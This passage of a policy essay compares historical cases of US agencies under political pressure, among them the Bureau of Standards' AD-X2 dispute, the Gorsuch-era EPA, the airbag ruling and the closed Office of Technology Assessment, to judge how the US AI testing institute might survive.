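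The two counts differ mainly because Kaufman compared two years half a century apart. An agency that Congress founded in 1933 and closed in 1943 existed in neither year, so his method misses short-lived agencies. He also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

Agencies that Lewis's data lists as terminated often survive in part. He treats an agency as terminated if it loses its name, location and functions together, even if its staff carry on elsewhere. Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, but gave its remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. A change of name alone doesn't count, so the US testing institute has not been terminated by this definition. If Congress moved it to the Energy Department with a new name and mission, it would count as terminated, even if the same people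 went on running the same tests.

Lewis also estimated that an agency's risk of ending in a given year rises by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and roughly doubles when one party controls the White House and Congress. In the same estimates, agencies created by statute are about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

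All three risk factors applied to the US institute in 2025. The Biden administration had created it by executive action, and a Republican president then took office with a Republican Congress. Together, the first two effects make the yearly risk a little over three times as high as before (1.67 × 2 ≈ 3.3). The Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 should roughly halve that risk. These estimates are loose for such a small body because Lewis left out offices too minor for the government's official manual.

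Politicians also have reasons to hesitate before closing an agency. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) point out in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that a closure is hard to undo and a replacement costs money. For a government that distrusts a young agency, it is cheaper to change the agency's instructions, as Howard Lutnick did with the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

### The battery additive

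The closest precedent involves the institute's parent, NIST, which in 1953 was called the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff had repeatedly tested AD-X2, a packet of salts that a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold to revive car batteries, and had found no effect. In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

Dwight Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired the board of a company that used the product and liked it. He got the ban suspended, then had the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, asked to resign. Weeks complained that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", according to Martin (2025) in *Physics Today*.

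Scientific societies organized a letter and telegram campaign. According to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*, nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, which would have wrecked several military programs. The Bureau's visiting committee, a group of outside experts that Congress had established, demanded Astin's return. Within a month Weeks let him stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau, and in August he made Astin's reinstatement permanent. Astin remained director until 1969.

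The Academy upheld the tests in October. Around the same time, the Post Office dropped its order against Ritchie's company because it could not prove intent to deceive, and he went on selling AD-X2. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory. The scientists had saved the Bureau's independence, but its finding no longer affected the product.

The Bureau's legal basis protected it but also strengthened Weeks's claim to run it. Congress had founded the Bureau by statute in 1901, but when it rewrote the law in 1950, it gave the Bureau's powers to the commerce secretary, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*.

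Outside support had not kept Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, in office. Leading scientists, including eight Nobel laureates, held a dinner in his honor, but he resigned in 1951 after years of accusations from the House Un-American Activities Committee.

The Bureau's funding and staffing were in worse shape than the dispute suggested. Its basic work, which Congress funded directly, fell from 1,330 man-years in 1950 to an estimated 933 in fiscal 1954, according to Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee* (1953). Meanwhile, military work had grown to 80% of the Bureau's budget. In September 1953 the government moved four weapons divisions to the Defense Department, along with about 1,600 staff and more than half of a $50 million budget, according to Physics Today's *NBS Loses Four Divisions* (1953).

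This loss probably helped the Bureau. The outside review, led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, found that secret military work had crowded the Bureau's laboratories, drawn away its staff and restricted their movements. Kelly's committee wanted the Bureau to stay in the Commerce Department and to regain its 1950 level of basic work within two years. The Bureau's budget recovered later in the decade, helped by alarm over the Soviet Sputnik satellites.

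Members of Congress who want to move the AI testing center to the Energy or War departments face a similar choice. The Bureau could give up its weapons work and still have a purpose, but a similar split would be harder for the center because its main job is testing models for national security risks.

Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and divided its work between two other services. The bureau had made unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives disliked the racial overtones of one of its community surveys in Mississippi. Scientists and industry had rallied to the Bureau of Standards when it produced inconvenient findings, but the Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful conservative farmers' group, had consistently opposed the economists.

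### The EPA under Anne Gorsuch

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to rein in regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Anne Gorsuch was reportedly chosen to run it partly because she responded favorably when the White House budget director asked about halving it, according to *EPA Under Siege* by EDGI, a network of researchers who follow environmental policy. Six weeks after she started, she announced plans to break up the Office of Enforcement and spread its staff among six other offices.

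Her budget plans were milder than her reputation suggests. She proposed cutting operating funds by 17%, while the White House had first wanted 36%, according to EDGI's *Burning Down the EPA* (2025). The agency's workforce still fell by 17%, from 13,078 in 1980 to 10,832 in 1983, according to EPA figures. The total budget is a poor measure of the damage, because nearly all of the first $1 billion cut came from grants for city sewage plants.

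The decline ended with a scandal. Committees in the Democratic-controlled House investigated why the agency was doing so little to clean up toxic waste sites under the new Superfund program. Gorsuch refused to hand over thousands of documents, and the House held her in contempt. A career official gave the committees much of the material. A court sentenced Rita Lavelle, who had run Superfund, to six months in prison for perjury, and Gorsuch and nearly 20 other officials resigned, according to The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges*.

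William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head, returned to run it. He and his successor, Lee Thomas, revived staff morale, rule-making and research, according to The Conversation's *Why Trump's EPA is far more vulnerable to attack*. But after three years of cuts, the workforce took four years to recover, passing its 1980 level only in 1987, and people who had left did not necessarily come back.

The environmental laws of the 1970s had stayed in force, so Ruckelshaus did not have to persuade anyone that the agency should regulate air and water. An AI testing center with no duties set by law would have to justify its work again after every change of government.

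Events since 2025 suggest that Congress still protects budgets better than staff. The Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 54.5%, but Congress approved $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026, only 3.5% less than the year before. Yet the agency's staff ceiling fell 19%, from 15,130 in 2024 to 12,312 in 2026, already a steeper drop than under Gorsuch.

### The airbag ruling

Courts can also limit deregulation, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when it ruled against the repeal of a car safety rule. In 1977 the Transportation Department had required carmakers to equip new cars with either airbags or seat belts that fastened by themselves. Reagan's officials repealed the rule in 1981, before it took effect. They reasoned that it might save few lives because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost every car, and drivers could detach them.

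State Farm and other insurers, which pay for injuries in crashes, challenged the repeal. The Court ruled in their favor because the officials had not explained why they didn't require airbags instead of the belts. An agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, much as it must for making one. The Court left the final decision to the department, which issued a new rule in 1984. Congress later required airbags in new cars.

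Agencies generally have to propose and justify the repeal of a formal regulation, but a president can revoke an executive order without doing so. If the Commerce Department had turned Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers into a final regulation in 2024, the department's next leaders would probably have had to go through that process to remove it.

A legal challenge would also have needed a plaintiff who could show harm. State Farm could show that the repeal would cost it money, but few people could claim a loss because a developer stopped sending test results to the government. Insurers might again have been natural plaintiffs, but those that exclude AI losses from their policies no longer have that financial stake.

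### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Its governing board was split evenly between the parties. By 1995 the office employed about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget. Republicans had just won both chambers and promised a smaller government, and they wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending first. They stopped funding the office, and it closed that September.

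Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists in law. The AI center could end up the same way even if Congress passed the bill to establish it, because a later Congress could refuse to fund it.

The office was vulnerable when control of Congress changed because Congress was its only customer. Many outsiders valued its public reports, but no industry needed them to sell a product, and no court could order Congress to keep funding the office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, eventually took over some of the office's work and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, almost 25 years later.

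### What protected the survivors

| Case | Legal basis | Outsiders with a stake | What limited the damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Statutes of 1901 and 1950 | Industry, the military, scientists | Protests and a threatened walkout | Director reinstated; basic work recovered later in the decade |
| EPA, 1981–1983 | Laws it had to enforce | States, environmental groups | House investigations and a scandal | Staff above the 1980 level by 1987 |
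| Airbag rule, 1981–1983 | A formal regulation | Insurers | The Supreme Court | Airbags became compulsory |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Statute of 1972 | Mainly Congress itself | Nothing | Closed |

Some of the agencies that survived had statutes behind them, but so did some that failed, so a statute was not enough by itself. Statutes seem to work best when they give an agency duties that outsiders can insist it perform, as the environmental laws did. All the survivors had people outside government who stood to lose something and could respond, for example by resigning, investigating or suing.

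Scandal is the least dependable protection for a technical agency. Gorsuch's fall required a House controlled by the opposition party, an official willing to leak documents and a crime that voters could understand. A quiet decline in the quality of tests provides none of these conditions.

The four famous cases, like Kaufman's sample, leave out small offices that closed without a fight, because people remember the agencies that fought back.

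### Young bodies without a statute

Presidents can easily remove bodies that they or their predecessors created. Eisenhower appointed the first presidential science adviser in 1957 and strengthened the advisory committee around him, and Richard Nixon abolished both the post and the committee in 1973. Nixon created the Council on Economic Policy that same year, and another board absorbed it a year later.

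The EPA is a partial exception. Nixon assembled it in 1970 from parts of five agencies through a reorganization plan, but Congress soon gave it major laws to enforce. When Reagan took office, it was ten years old and had about 13,000 staff. The US testing institute was fourteen months old when Trump returned to office, and Congress had passed no law specifically for it.

The institute may be better compared to a unit inside one of these agencies. NIST's statute protects NIST, as the environmental laws protected the EPA, but those laws didn't stop Gorsuch from breaking up the EPA's Office of Enforcement within weeks. By that standard, the institute did well to keep its offices, its budget and many of its experts.

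The institute's relationship with industry probably explains much of this. Many of the companies that the EPA regulated wanted it weaker, whereas the institute regulated nobody. Leading AI developers wanted the institute to last, much as industrialists had defended the Bureau of Standards.

Companies that value a free expert test have less reason to defend the tester's right to publish the result or delay a product, so their support has limits. Astin got his job back in 1953, but Collin Burns, the dismissed leader of the AI center, did not.

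Britain's institute also has no statutory basis, but it has already outlasted the Conservative government that founded it. That is mildly encouraging, because British ministers have tended to close agencies that earlier ministers created. Between 1989 and 2012, how well an executive agency met its targets made no detectable difference to its chance of survival.

The new US House majority will have the same power to demand documents that earlier majorities used against Gorsuch. It could start with the center's unpublished assessments of American models. If officials refuse, the dispute could draw more attention to the center than its test results have.
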